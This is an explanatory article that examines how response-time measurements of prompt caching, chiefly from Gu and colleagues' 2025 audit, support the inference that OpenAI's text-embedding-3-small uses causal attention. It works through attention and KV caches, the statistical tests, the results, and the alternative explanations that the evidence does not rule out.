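# Inferring model architecture from prompt caching: OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small

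## Why prompt caching depends on a model's architecture

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports timing evidence that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small is a decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The model responded faster when a new input began with the same text as a recent one, even though the two ended differently.

Text-embedding-3-small is an embedding model, which turns a text into one list of numbers, called an embedding, so that software can compare texts by meaning. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists search, clustering and classification among the uses of embeddings. OpenAI runs the model on its own servers and sells access through an API, which receives text from a customer's program and returns the embedding. A customer can therefore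 observe the embedding and how long it takes to arrive, but not the model itself. Whether the delay can reveal anything about the model's design depends on how a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, processes a text.

### Attention, keys and values

The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Every token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that depends only on the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises them. Most of the computation in a layer handles each token separately. Attention is the only step in which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens.

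From the vector that enters the layer, attention computes three new ones for each token: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying the query of one token by the key of another gives a score, and the scores determine how much of each value the first token takes in. Written out, token i receives

oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The weights w add up to one, so the result is a weighted average of values.

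Architectures differ in the range of these sums. With causal attention, each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it, so j and m run from 1 to i. With bidirectional attention, each token draws on every token in the input, including later ones. A decoder-only transformer, the usual design for chat models, is a single stack of layers with causal attention. An encoder is a transformer, or part of one, that processes its input with bidirectional attention. Google's BERT is the best-known example. An encoder-decoder model uses an encoder to process the input and a second stack of layers to generate the output.

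A model uses a token's query only to compute that token's output, but it uses the token's key and value for other tokens too, so keys and values are worth storing. The KV cache stores them for each token at each layer. When a chat model generates a new token, it uses the stored keys and values of all the tokens before it instead of processing the earlier text again. With prefix caching, the server also reuses the KV cache from an earlier request when a new request begins with the same tokens. This gives the right answer only if the stored keys and values match those the model would have computed for the new request.

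### One example through two layers

Gu and colleagues illustrate a shared beginning with the inputs "a b c d" and "a b c x". Suppose a server has just processed "a b c d" and now receives "a b c x". Whether it can reuse what it stored for a, b and c depends on the model's architecture.

We can answer this with a toy two-layer transformer. Each token's vector is a single number: 1 for a, 2 for b, 3 for c, 4 for d and 8 for x. A token's key and value both equal the number that enters the layer, and every query is zero, so attention takes a plain average over the tokens in its range.

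| Keys and values of a, b and c | In "a b c d" | In "a b c x" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, either kind of attention | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Layer 2, causal attention | 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1.5, 2 |
| Layer 2, bidirectional attention | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 |

At the first layer, no token has received information from the others, so the keys and values for a, b and c are the same in both inputs under either kind of attention. At the second layer, they stay the same only under causal attention. There, b becomes the average of 1 and 2, and c the average of 1, 2 and 3, regardless of the fourth token. Under bidirectional attention, every token becomes the average of all four, which is 2.5 when the input ends in d and 3.5 when it ends in x.

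Real transformers use long vectors and learned weights, and they add each token's previous vector to the attention output, but the pattern is the same. If the vectors of a, b and c are the same in both inputs when they enter a causal layer, they are the same when they leave it, because the layer computes them from nothing else. They are the same when they enter the first layer, so they are the same after every layer. In a bidirectional layer, the fourth token adds its own value to the average, and its key appears in the denominator of every weight, so the weights on a, b and c also change.

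Exact prefix caching therefore works for causal models but not for encoders. A server that stored an encoder's keys and values could safely reuse only those of the first layer, which saves very little computation because every token must still go through the rest of the network. The other layers' stored keys and values remain valid only when the whole input repeats, and in that case the server could store the finished embedding instead. This is why it matters that the inputs in the finding about OpenAI's model had different endings.

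The match also has to start at the first token. Gu and colleagues give the example of a cached text, "The quick brown fox jumps". For the input "The quick brown fox runs", the model can reuse the cached results for the first four words. For "A quick brown fox jumps", it can reuse nothing, although four of the five words are the same, because the result for every later word depends on the first one.

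### Reading off the embedding

The last layer outputs one vector per token, but an embedding model has to return one vector for the whole text, so it reduces them to one in a step called pooling. *Pooling Models*, part of the manual for vLLM, a widely used open-source program that runs language models on servers, describes three common methods. Models like BERT usually take the vector of the first token, a special marker placed there for this purpose. Models like GPT usually take the vector of the last token. A growing number of models average the vectors of all tokens.

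The first two habits follow from the attention pattern. In a causal model, only the last token's representation depends on the entire text. The toy model's output at the last token is 1.75 for "a b c d" and 2 for "a b c x", while its output at the first token would be 1 for both. A server that reuses the cached prefix still computes the last token, so it returns the correct embedding for each input. In an encoder, every token's representation depends on the whole input, so the embedding can be read from the first token as well as from the last.

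### What serving software supports

OpenAI does not publish the software that serves its models, but open serving software such as vLLM shows how engineers handle the constraint. vLLM splits each input into blocks of tokens and stores the keys and values of every full block under a hash, a short code that identifies it. According to *Automatic Prefix Caching*, in vLLM's manual, vLLM computes the hash from the tokens in the block and all the tokens before it. The hash does not depend on later tokens, which is safe only if those tokens cannot affect the stored keys and values. In the manual's example, which uses four-token blocks, a 14-token request shares its first 10 tokens with an earlier request and reuses the stored keys and values for 8 of them, because only half of the third block matches.

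vLLM turns off prefix caching for models that read the prompt bidirectionally. The case in its code is the prefix language model, which reads the prompt with bidirectional attention and then writes its answer token by token, exactly as a causal model would. Such a model has a KV cache, but the developers note that prefix caching would "corrupt the bidirectional prefill" (the processing of the prompt). A KV cache alone therefore does not make reuse across requests safe.

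Prefix caching currently works for some embedding models. vLLM's *Features* marks it as partly compatible with pooling models, vLLM's name for models that return vectors instead of text, and as incompatible with encoder-decoder models. To use it, a pooling model must have causal attention and either last-token pooling or "all" pooling, which returns a vector for every token. Averaging is not listed, even for causal models, probably because an average needs the final vector of every token, including those the server skipped, and a KV cache holds only keys and values. A provider could store the final vectors too, so this is a limit of vLLM and not of causal models in general.

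A causal embedding model with last-token pooling can use prefix caching, because it needs only the final vector of the last token and the stored keys and values of the earlier tokens. In a thread on vLLM's forum, *How to expose v1/audio/transcriptions router for custom models*, an automated assistant replied that embedding models do not support prefix caching because they need the hidden states of the full prompt and cannot reuse partial computation. That reason is wrong for this kind of model, but the reply may have been accurate about support in an older version of vLLM, since the guide to the current engine describes the feature as "newly available for last-pooling models".

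Amazon's documentation agrees with vLLM's. AWS's *Qwen3-Embedding Model Recipe*, written for Amazon's Trainium chips, lists prefix caching as supported for Qwen3-Embedding, an open-weight model family (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). According to the recipe, caching should help when many requests share a long opening, such as a fixed task instruction or a constant document preamble. AWS's *Pooling models on Trainium*, updated in August 2026, explains that an embedding model stops after the prefill but still has a KV cache, because each prompt token uses the keys and values of earlier tokens. The page also says that such a workload "never reads the KV cache back". This is true of a single request processed in one go, but with prefix caching on, a later request does read the cache.

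However, a provider may not use prefix caching even when a model supports it. AWS's *Tutorial* for the same model recommends disabling prefix caching for short texts with no shared prefix, which it describes as "the common embedding case". It adds that caching does not improve throughput if the shared prefix is shorter than one segment, the unit in which Amazon's software processes prompts. The smallest segment the software allows is 512 tokens. Failing to find a speed-up is therefore weak evidence about a model's architecture, because the provider may run a causal model with caching turned off, or the shared text may have been too short.

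### Why a hit is faster

A cache hit is a request that reuses stored computation, and a cache miss is one that does not. Suppose a causal model receives an input of 1,000 tokens, the first 950 of which are cached. On a miss, all 1,000 tokens go through every layer. On a hit, only the last 50 do, so the work done on each token separately falls to 5 per cent. Attention falls slightly less, because the queries of the 50 new tokens must also be compared with the stored keys of the other 950. Each layer makes 500,500 comparisons of a query with a key on a miss (1,000 × 1,001 / 2) and 48,775 on a hit, or about 10 per cent as many. The time saved is smaller than these counts suggest, because a request also spends time on the network and in queues, which caching does not reduce.

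Prompt caching saves work only in processing the prompt, so it shortens the time to first token, the delay before a model's first output. AWS's *How to use vLLM Neuron features in your deployment* gives this as the benefit of prefix caching. A chat model's total response time also depends on the length of its answer, so an outsider has to separate the time to first token from the time spent writing the rest. Gu and colleagues treat an embedding as the first and only "token" of the response, so for an embedding model the time to first token is the time until the embedding arrives. Anyone with access to the API can measure this delay, and Gu and colleagues' audit is a statistical comparison of many such measurements.

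### Why the question is open for embedding models

Virtually all chat models are decoder-only, as Gu and colleagues point out, so the same observation about a chat model would tell us little new. Causal attention greatly benefits a model that writes text one token at a time, because the keys and values of the existing text stay valid as the text grows. With bidirectional attention throughout, each new token would change the vectors of all the earlier ones, and the model would have to process the whole text again at every step.

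An embedding model doesn't generate text, so this pressure is absent, and letting every token attend to the whole text is appealing when the aim is to represent the whole text. Zhang and colleagues describe a progression from embedding models built on encoders, through encoder-decoder models, to more recent ones built on decoder-only language models. Their survey gives equal weight to the older BERT-type models because these remain important in practice.

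Current open-weight embedding models include both causal and bidirectional ones. Qwen3-Embedding, from Alibaba's Qwen team, comes in versions of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. AWS notes that all three have the same declared causal architecture as the team's text-generating models, and the embedding comes from the last token. NVIDIA's llama-3.2-nv-embedqa-1b-v2 is bidirectional. A change log for it on a site run by the security company Palo Alto Networks includes a setting that turns on bidirectional attention, and a May 2026 entry records a revision to the code for the bidirectional mask, which determines which tokens each token may draw on.

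The NVIDIA model is based on Llama 3.2, a decoder-only language model from Meta. Its developers kept the network but replaced its causal attention pattern, which makes the model an encoder for caching purposes. Keeping the causal pattern is at least as easy. AWS documents a single option that removes the part of a text-generating model that predicts the next token, adds a pooling step and leaves the rest unchanged. OpenAI, which already has decoder-only chat models, could have taken either route or trained an encoder separately.

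## Testing for prompt caching by timing responses

Gu and colleagues ran their audit from computers in California in September and early October 2024. They tested 22 APIs from 17 providers, since some providers offered several models. Text-embedding-3-small appeared twice, once on OpenAI's own API and once on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They mainly wanted to find out which providers cache prompts and whether different customers share a cache. Response times can reveal both, and a leak of information through how long a system takes to answer is called a timing side channel.

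### Attempted hits and certain misses

The audit compares response times from two procedures. To time a cache miss, the researchers send a new random prompt and measure the time to first token. To time a cache hit, they first send a random prompt one or more times so that the server caches it. They then send a probe, which is a prompt with the same beginning, and time only the probe. Gu and colleagues call the earlier priming requests "victim requests" because in a privacy attack they would come from another user.

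Each prompt consists of 5,000 random letters, upper and lower case, separated by spaces, as in "m x N j R". The usual methods of splitting text into tokens break it at spaces, so each letter is one token and the researchers know exactly how many tokens two prompts share. Random letters also make the misses practically certain. With 52 possible letters, the probability that two prompts share their first 15 tokens is 1 in 52¹⁵, which is less than 1 in 10²⁵. The hits are less certain. A probe may reach a server that received none of the priming requests, so some of the second procedure's attempted hits are misses.

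Each test uses 250 timings of each kind. The researchers collect them in random order, so a busy period at the provider affects both groups about equally. With 25 priming requests per probe, one test uses roughly 34 million tokens. For the chat models in the audit, that cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

Client timing runs on the researcher's computer and includes network delays. Server timing is the provider's measurement, which some APIs return with the response. It gives a stronger signal because it excludes network delays. *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, an earlier version of the paper that Gu, Li and colleagues wrote as a Stanford student project, reports server timings in more than half of the APIs, often in undocumented fields. OpenAI's embedding API provided them, while Azure's allowed only client timing.

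### The statistical test

If an API does not cache prompts, both procedures produce only misses, and the two groups of timings come from the same distribution. Gu and colleagues check whether the distributions differ with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest vertical gap between the two groups' cumulative curves, which show the share of responses that arrived within any given time. If some probes hit the cache, the curve for attempted hits rises earlier. The audit uses a one-sided test, which counts only gaps where attempted hits are faster. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, which suits response times because a few requests often take much longer than the rest.

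The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the API does not cache. Gu and colleagues set the threshold at 10⁻⁸. Running several tests makes a false positive more likely, so they apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The threshold falls to 5 × 10⁻⁹ when both client and server timings are available. Tests with a shared prefix try up to three different numbers of priming requests, which lowers it further, to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹.

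### Four levels of audit

The audit has four levels, and an API goes on to the next only if the researchers detect caching at the current one.

1. Same prompt, one user. The probe repeats the whole prompt after 25 priming requests.
2. Shared prefix, one user. The probe shares the first 95 per cent of the prompt, or 4,750 tokens, and differs in the last 250.
3. Shared prefix, one organisation. The priming requests and the probe come from different users who belong to the same organisation, a group of accounts with common billing.
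4. Shared prefix, across organisations. The two users belong to different organisations.

In the shared-prefix tests, the researchers start with one priming request, then try 5 and then 25, and stop at the first significant result.

Only the shared-prefix tests give evidence about architecture, because exact prefix caching requires causal attention. The same-prompt test does not, because a provider can store finished embeddings for any kind of model. Whether the priming requests came from the same user or a different organisation matters for privacy, but for the architecture question the three shared-prefix levels are repeated measurements of the same effect.

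### Results for text-embedding-3-small

With 1 or 5 priming requests, Gu and colleagues detected no caching in the shared-prefix tests of OpenAI's embedding model, and the twelve p-values ranged from 0.03 to 0.41. With 25, every shared-prefix test was significant by both timing methods. The gaps in the table are calculated from the p-values with a formula explained below and do not appear in the paper.

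| Test with 25 priming requests | p, client timing | p, server timing | Gap, client | Gap, server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, one user | 7.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Shared prefix, one user | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Shared prefix, one organisation | 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Shared prefix, across organisations | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.41 | 0.41 |

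In the table, the client p-value for the same-prompt test is 7.6 × 10⁻⁹, which is above the corrected threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁹. This contradicts Gu and colleagues' statement that all available timing methods gave significant p-values wherever they detected caching. The version published in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference, contains the same p-value and the same statement. The error has little effect on the conclusion because the server p-value is below the threshold, which is enough under a Bonferroni correction, and the argument about architecture depends on the shared-prefix tests, whose p-values are far below it.

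Azure's copy of the model showed the same pattern. With one priming request, the p-values were 0.20 for a single user and 0.46 across organisations. With five, they were 0.0006 and 0.02, still far above the significance threshold. With 25, they fell to 6.9 × 10⁻⁴² and 1.3 × 10⁻²¹. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a fluke on OpenAI's servers. The Azure result is less useful as an independent check, because Microsoft may run the model with the same serving software as OpenAI.

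### From a p-value to a share of hits

A tiny p-value shows that the two groups differ, but not by how much. With groups of equal size, we can calculate the gap from the p-value, though the paper doesn't include this calculation.

Sort all 500 timings from fastest to slowest and count how many of each kind have arrived at each point. Let k be the largest lead that the attempted hits ever have over the misses. With n timings in each group, the one-sided test gives

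p = C(2n, n − k) / C(2n, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts every possible order of the two kinds of timing, all equally likely if there is no caching. The numerator counts the orders in which the attempted hits lead by k or more at some point.

For n = 250, a p-value of 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ means k = 90. At some response time, 90 more attempted hits than misses had arrived, so the gap between the curves was 90/250, or 0.36. By the same formula, the client timings in the same-prompt test had a lead of 68, just short of the 69 needed to pass.

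The gap also gives a minimum estimate of the share of probes that hit the cache. If the probes that missed took as long as ordinary misses, they could add to the gap only by chance, so the gap should be no larger than the share that hit. A gap of 0.36, with a sampling error of a few hundredths, therefore suggests that at least about a third of the probes hit the cache.

Gu and colleagues also summarise the difference as average precision. It is calculated by labelling the fastest responses as attempted hits and gradually moving the cut-off towards slower ones. Precision is the share of labelled responses that are attempted hits, and recall is the share of all attempted hits that have a label. Average precision is the mean of precision over all levels of recall. A perfect separation scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 when the groups are equal in size. OpenAI's embedding model scored 0.78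 with client timing and 0.79 with server timing, and Azure's copy scored 0.80.

These modest scores are about what we would expect if hits were easy to recognise but many probes missed. If 41 per cent of probes hit, every hit was faster than every miss, and the other probes were indistinguishable from misses, average precision would be 0.78.

Individual server timings support this reading. Gu and colleagues report three series in which they sent the same prompt to OpenAI's embedding model 25 times. Of the 75 responses, 21 took between 0.032 and 0.040 seconds, one took 0.063 seconds, and the other 53 took at least 0.075 seconds. The researchers chose these series as illustrations, so they may be clearer than most. Because the prompts were identical, the timings show how easily a cache hit can be detected, but not what the server stored.

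### Why one priming request was not enough

One priming request was enough to detect caching in most of the APIs where Gu and colleagues found it. Only the two copies of text-embedding-3-small needed 25. The researchers suggest that the provider may have several servers with separate caches and send each request to one of them at random. More priming requests would then cache the prompt on more servers, making the probe more likely to reach one of them.

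An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 50 servers, each with its own cache, and every request goes to a random one. After v priming requests, the probability that the probe reaches a server with the stored prompt is

1 − (1 − 1/50)ᵛ

| Priming requests | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 25 | 40% |

In the shared-prefix tests, the corrected threshold requires a lead of at least 71 out of 250, or a gap of 0.284. Hit rates of 2 or 10 per cent would almost never produce a gap that large, while 40 per cent usually would. The model could therefore have been caching prompts throughout, even though the tests with 1 and 5 priming requests found nothing. The only support for the figure of 50 is that it gives a hit rate close to the observed gaps, and real routing is probably less simple.

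The three printed series also fit this explanation. Fast responses are scattered among slow ones and become more common as the series go on. If every request went to the same server, all responses after the first should be fast. Across the three series, 5 of the first 36 responses (12 per series) were fast, compared with 17 of the last 39 (13 per series).

OpenAI's current guide to prompt caching describes a similar arrangement for its text-generating models. Cached data is stored on individual machines, and a request can reuse it only if it reaches a machine with a match. However, OpenAI routes requests partly by a hash of the prompt's opening tokens rather than at random, so similar prompts tend to reach the same machine, though traffic above 15 requests per minute can overflow to others. Such routing could explain why one priming request was enough for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI chat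 model, but the guide describes the service in 2026, and the audit took place in 2024.

### Checks against known caches

A very small p-value rules out chance, but not other differences between the two procedures. For example, a probe that comes straight after as many as 25 long requests might be faster for reasons unrelated to caching. The results for other models make this unlikely. In 13 of the 22 APIs, the same-prompt test with 25 priming requests found no significant speedup, with p-values between 0.17 and 0.96. If a burst of requests alone sped up the next one, some of these APIs should have shown the effect too.

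The best checks of the timing test come from two chat models whose providers had described their caches, and the results matched both descriptions. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching in the API*, published on 1 October 2024, states that organisations do not share prompt caches. In the audit of GPT-4o mini, client timing with one priming request gave p = 9.5 × 10⁻²⁷ for a single user and p = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ for two users in one organisation. The test detected no caching across organisations, even with 25 priming requests (p = 0.41 with client timing and 0.94 with server timing). For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, it detected clear caching within an organisation but none across organisations after 25 priming requests (p = 0.87).

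Both of these are chat models. Gu and colleagues never tried the method on an embedding model known to be causal, because they could not find an API that served an open-weight, decoder-only embedding model. OpenAI's prompt caching announcement does not list any embedding models, so there was no official description to compare with the timings for text-embedding-3-small. The cache sharing across organisations also differed from what OpenAI had announced for its chat models, which suggests that the embedding model used a separate cache or different settings.

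### When the test misses a cache

The audit also produced a false negative. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports how many tokens of each prompt came from its cache, and Gu and colleagues used these counts to confirm that their probes were hits. But the timings showed no significant difference. The same-prompt test gave p = 0.75, and a two-sided test, which would also have detected slower hits, was not significant either. Some of the other 12 APIs with negative results may have been caching prompts too.

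Gu and colleagues also varied prompt length for Meta's Llama models at three providers. Average precision was fairly high and stable for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more, but fell to the level of guessing as prompts became very short. Shortening the shared prefix had the same effect. Average precision had no clear relationship with model size, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Prompts of 5,000 tokens were therefore a good choice, and someone who repeated the test with short texts could easily miss a cache.

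Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, used a similar method between 12 November and 8 December 2025, with prompts of 4,096 tokens and the same threshold of 10⁻⁸, and compared the timings with the providers' own counts of cached tokens. For GPT-4o mini, used directly from one account, the provider reported that nearly all of the shared prefix came from the cache in more than half of the probes. The mean response time was 0.784 seconds for these attempted hits and 0.825 seconds for misses (p = 0.13). A year earlier, the same model had shown a highly significant timing difference. Fahey does not explain the change, but it shows that a timing signal can disappear while a provider continues to report cache hits.

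Token counts may not perfectly record reuse either. OpenAI's guide says that, for newer models, a request eligible for the cached price does not always reuse stored keys and values or get a faster response.

Token counts from Groq, a company that runs open-weight models on its own chips, confirmed caching within one account. But attempted hits were slower than misses, averaging 0.766 seconds compared with 0.460 (p = 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹). A one-sided test like that of Gu and colleagues checks only whether hits are faster, so it could miss this kind of cache.

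Fahey mainly asked whether customers of OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many AI providers, shared a cache. They did, because OpenRouter sent their requests under its own accounts. At Fireworks, another provider of open-weight models, the timings clearly showed the sharing (p = 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵). At Groq, the timing test did not reach the threshold (p = 0.0017), but the token counts showed a cache hit for every probe.

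Gu and colleagues showed that someone who already has a particular text can use these timings to test whether a prompt with the same beginning is in the cache. They report that they could not reconstruct other users' prompts from the timings in practice, although they do not claim that it is impossible. Fahey also writes, incorrectly, that they showed it was feasible.

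## From a cache hit to a conclusion about architecture

In the shared-prefix tests, text-embedding-3-small often responded faster when a server had recently processed another text with the same first 4,750 tokens. Gu and colleagues conclude that the model is a decoder-only transformer. Their argument has three premises:

1. Cache hits occur between inputs that share a beginning but have different endings.
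2. The reuse is exact. Apart from rounding, a hit returns the same embedding that the model would compute from scratch.
3. The model is a transformer.

Therefore, the model's attention is causal.

The argument rules out bidirectional attention. If the model used it, a server could reuse almost nothing after the ending changed, as the two-layer example showed, so a cache hit would save almost no time.

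Gu and colleagues acknowledge the third premise, introducing their conclusion with the word "Assuming". They say less about the second.

### Stored outputs or stored computation

The p-values of the shared-prefix tests make chance an unlikely explanation for the speed-up, but a provider could produce the same speed-up without reusing anything inside the model. Some caching systems store finished outputs and return them for any new input that closely resembles an old one. Two prompts that share 95 per cent of their tokens might be similar enough. Gu and colleagues checked for this by changing the end of the prompt. The embedding changed too, so the API was not simply returning the embedding of the earlier text.

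A server could also save time by caching the text's tokens, whatever the model's architecture. However, splitting 10,000 characters into tokens normally takes a few milliseconds, and cache hits saved more than 50.

The three series of 25 identical requests give further evidence about what the server stored, because Gu and colleagues also printed the first five coordinates of each embedding. The table summarises one series.

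| Responses | Number | Server timing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 | 0.032 to 0.039 s | The same in all six |
| Usual | 15 | 0.076 to 0.124 s | The same in all fifteen |
| Other | 4 | 0.100 to 0.280 s | Different each time |

The first fast response came on the tenth request, and its embedding matched none of the previous nine. A server that had stored a finished embedding should have returned one of those nine. The other two series show the same pattern, with the first fast response on the sixth request and the second request, respectively. The server therefore seems to have recomputed part of the result, even though the whole prompt was a repeat. We would expect this from prefix caching in a causal model, which still has to process the last token to get its final vector.

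### Why fast responses return slightly different embeddings

In this series, the fast embedding differs from the usual one by between 0.000002 and 0.00005 in the five printed coordinates. Gu and colleagues report differences of about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per coordinate across prompts. They suggest that the server computes keys and values at one numerical precision and stores them at a lower one. A hit would then use rounded keys and values, while a miss would use the originals.

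This is plausible, because the number format of a KV cache can affect a model's output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) examines 59 maths prompts for which a small language model gave different outputs in two 16-bit formats. When the model ran in one format with a KV cache from the other, it chose the same token as in the cache's format in 35.6 per cent of cases.

Rounding could also produce the differences, even if the cache stores values without losing precision. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each 0.004 is rounded away, while 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. The hardware processes thousands of tokens together on a miss but only the uncached ones on a hit, so it may add the same terms in a different order.

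*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports this kind of difference in open-weight chat models, with the KV cache in the same 16-bit format throughout. One experiment used 100 maths questions and reset the cache to a known state before each uncached run. The cached and uncached procedures each gave identical text when repeated, but their outputs differed from each other on 2 questions when the model's weights were in 16-bit format, and on 43 to 60 when the weights were more heavily compressed. The study attributes these differences to the order of additions but did not confirm this by inspecting the computation, and it makes no claim about commercial APIs.

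Such differences seem to be a common side effect of prefix caching. In tests of three model families, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that turning caching on changed the generated text for 30 to 52 per cent of prompts.

Both explanations predict one embedding for hits and a slightly different one for misses, so OpenAI's data cannot distinguish between them. Which one is correct makes little difference to the architecture question, because the server reuses keys and values in both cases.

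A small difference from the usual embedding is not enough to identify a hit, though. The four "other" embeddings in the table differ from the usual one by up to 0.00013, more than the fast embedding does, and one of them came from the first request, which was certainly a miss. Gu and colleagues suggest that some requests ran on different GPU models, which can round differently. An exact match with the fast embedding is better evidence of a hit. In the second series, one response took 0.063 seconds, between the fast and usual times, but its embedding matched the six fast ones, so it was probably a delayed hit.

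### Is the reuse exact?

These series cannot test the second premise because all the prompts in a series were identical. When the whole input repeats, even an encoder's stored keys and values are correct. The premise matters when prompts share a beginning but end differently, and Gu and colleagues do not report comparing the embedding from such a hit with the embedding of the same text from a miss.

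Gu and colleagues cite methods that reuse keys and values even when the prefixes do not match exactly, although this changes the model's behaviour. A provider could do the same with an encoder, keeping the outdated keys and values for the first 4,750 tokens and recomputing only those for the last 250. Since most of the text would be the same, the error might be small enough to go unnoticed.

Prefix caching with a bidirectional model would still be a strange choice for an embedding service. The same text would get different embeddings depending on what the server had processed before, although customers rely on comparing embeddings made at different times. If the cache were shared across organisations, one customer's text would also affect another's embeddings. vLLM avoids these errors by turning off prefix caching for bidirectional models.

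A direct test would take only a few requests. The tester primes the cache with a text, sends a version with a new ending once, and keeps the embedding if the response is fast. After the cache expires, the tester sends the second version again. If the two embeddings differ by about 10⁻⁴ or less, the reuse is probably exact. If the difference is larger, or depends on how the priming text ended, the server is reusing outdated results.

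### Models that are not transformers

The third premise excludes other networks that process text from left to right. A recurrent network takes one token at a time and updates a fixed-size summary of the text so far, called its state. State-space models, a newer family, work similarly. In both, the state after token 4,750 does not depend on any later token, so a server can save it and continue with a different ending. The reuse would be exact, and the timing test would give the same result as for a causal transformer.

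Varying the length of the shared text would not reliably distinguish a transformer from a recurrent network. A server can reuse a transformer's KV cache up to any token, but can resume a recurrent network only from a point where it saved the state. But providers also restrict where a transformer's cache can match, so both designs could show hits at only a few lengths.

The evidence that the model is a transformer therefore comes from outside the timing data, mainly from OpenAI's earlier models. If the model were not a transformer, part of the conclusion would still hold, namely that the results for earlier tokens do not depend on later ones.

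### An encoder applied to separate pieces

The conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true. Suppose a provider has an encoder that accepts at most 512 tokens. To embed a longer text, the provider cuts it into 512-token pieces, runs the encoder on each piece separately and averages the resulting vectors. Every token attends to every other token within its piece, but no information passes between pieces.

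A 5,000-token prompt would give nine full pieces and a final piece of 392 tokens. The full pieces cover the first 4,608 tokens, which are all within the 4,750-token shared prefix. A server that had stored the vectors for the full pieces would need to process only the final piece, about 8 per cent of the prompt. Even with bidirectional attention, the response would be faster, the embedding would change with the ending, and the reuse would be exact.

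The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that the model processes the input as one sequence. There is no evidence that OpenAI splits inputs in this way, but the published tests do not rule it out. The small differences in the fast embeddings are slight evidence against it, because when a whole prompt repeats, averaging stored vectors should return the usual embedding exactly, unless the server rounded the vectors before storing them.

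Comparing the embedding of a long text with those of its pieces would show whether the provider averages the pieces' embeddings. If it does, the long text's embedding is a weighted sum of the embeddings the pieces receive when sent alone. For a text split into ten pieces, the tester can look for ten weights that reproduce the long text's embedding. Text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536 numbers by default, far too many for ten weights to match by chance. The tester would have to try several piece lengths because the one the provider uses would be unknown.

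A second test is to prime the cache with a prompt, change only its first token, and time the response. With ordinary prefix caching, the whole match is lost. If the prompt is split into separate pieces, only the first piece changes and the others can be reused, so the response should still be fast. The audit did not test this, because every deliberate miss used an entirely new prompt.

### What OpenAI had already published

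Gu and colleagues write that OpenAI had released no information about the architecture of its embedding models. This claim is too strong if it covers earlier models, because *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of OpenAI embedding models with 300 million to 175 billion parameters.

Two design details in OpenAI's paper "Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training" suggest causal attention. The researchers started training their text models from existing GPT models, which are decoder-only. They also took the embedding from the last layer's vector for a marker at the end of the text, which is the usual choice for causal models. The paper calls the model a "Transformer encoder", but researchers often use "encoder" for any network that turns an input into a vector, whatever its attention pattern.

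Neelakantan and colleagues do not state the attention pattern, and starting from a GPT model does not determine it, because developers can remove the causal restriction during further training, as NVIDIA did with its Llama-based embedding model. The paper also does not describe text-embedding-3-small, a later model that OpenAI could have designed differently.

Even so, a reader of the 2022 paper would have had good reason to expect a causal transformer before seeing any timings, which makes the conclusion more credible and less surprising. The audit adds evidence about the later model itself. The alternatives are also less likely given the earlier design, since a recurrent network or an encoder run on separate pieces would have departed from it.

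### Why a missing hit proves little

A lack of prefix hits doesn't show that a model is an encoder, because a change in OpenAI's caching rules can also remove them. In July 2026, a developer reported in *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the chat model GPT-5.6 reused a prompt only when the whole prompt was identical. When the developer repeated a 3,887-token prompt after three seconds, the API reported every token as cached. When only the final message changed, it reported none. The older models GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o mini still matched partial prefixes.

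GPT-5.6 could reuse prefixes throughout, although by the reverse argument it would look like an encoder whose provider stores finished results. OpenAI had changed where the cache can match. By default, GPT-5.6 saves a prompt only up to a breakpoint at the end of the latest message, so a request that shares only the text before that point has no saved endpoint to match. When the developer placed an explicit breakpoint after the unchanged text, requests with different endings reused all 4,199 tokens before it. OpenAI confirms the rule in its guide and recommends the same fix.

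The length of the prompt's ending may matter too. In *Prompt cache*, a forum thread from June 2026, developers reported no cache match on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 whenever the final message was longer than about 500 tokens, even with about 67,000 shared tokens. Gu and colleagues' audit used 250-token endings, so repeating it with longer ones might give a different result for reasons unrelated to architecture.

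In their audit, Gu and colleagues detected caching for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a decoder-only model, at Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton and Perplexity, but not at Hyperbolic, OctoAI or Together. The architecture was the same at all seven providers, so the difference must come from how they served the model or how well the test worked at each one.

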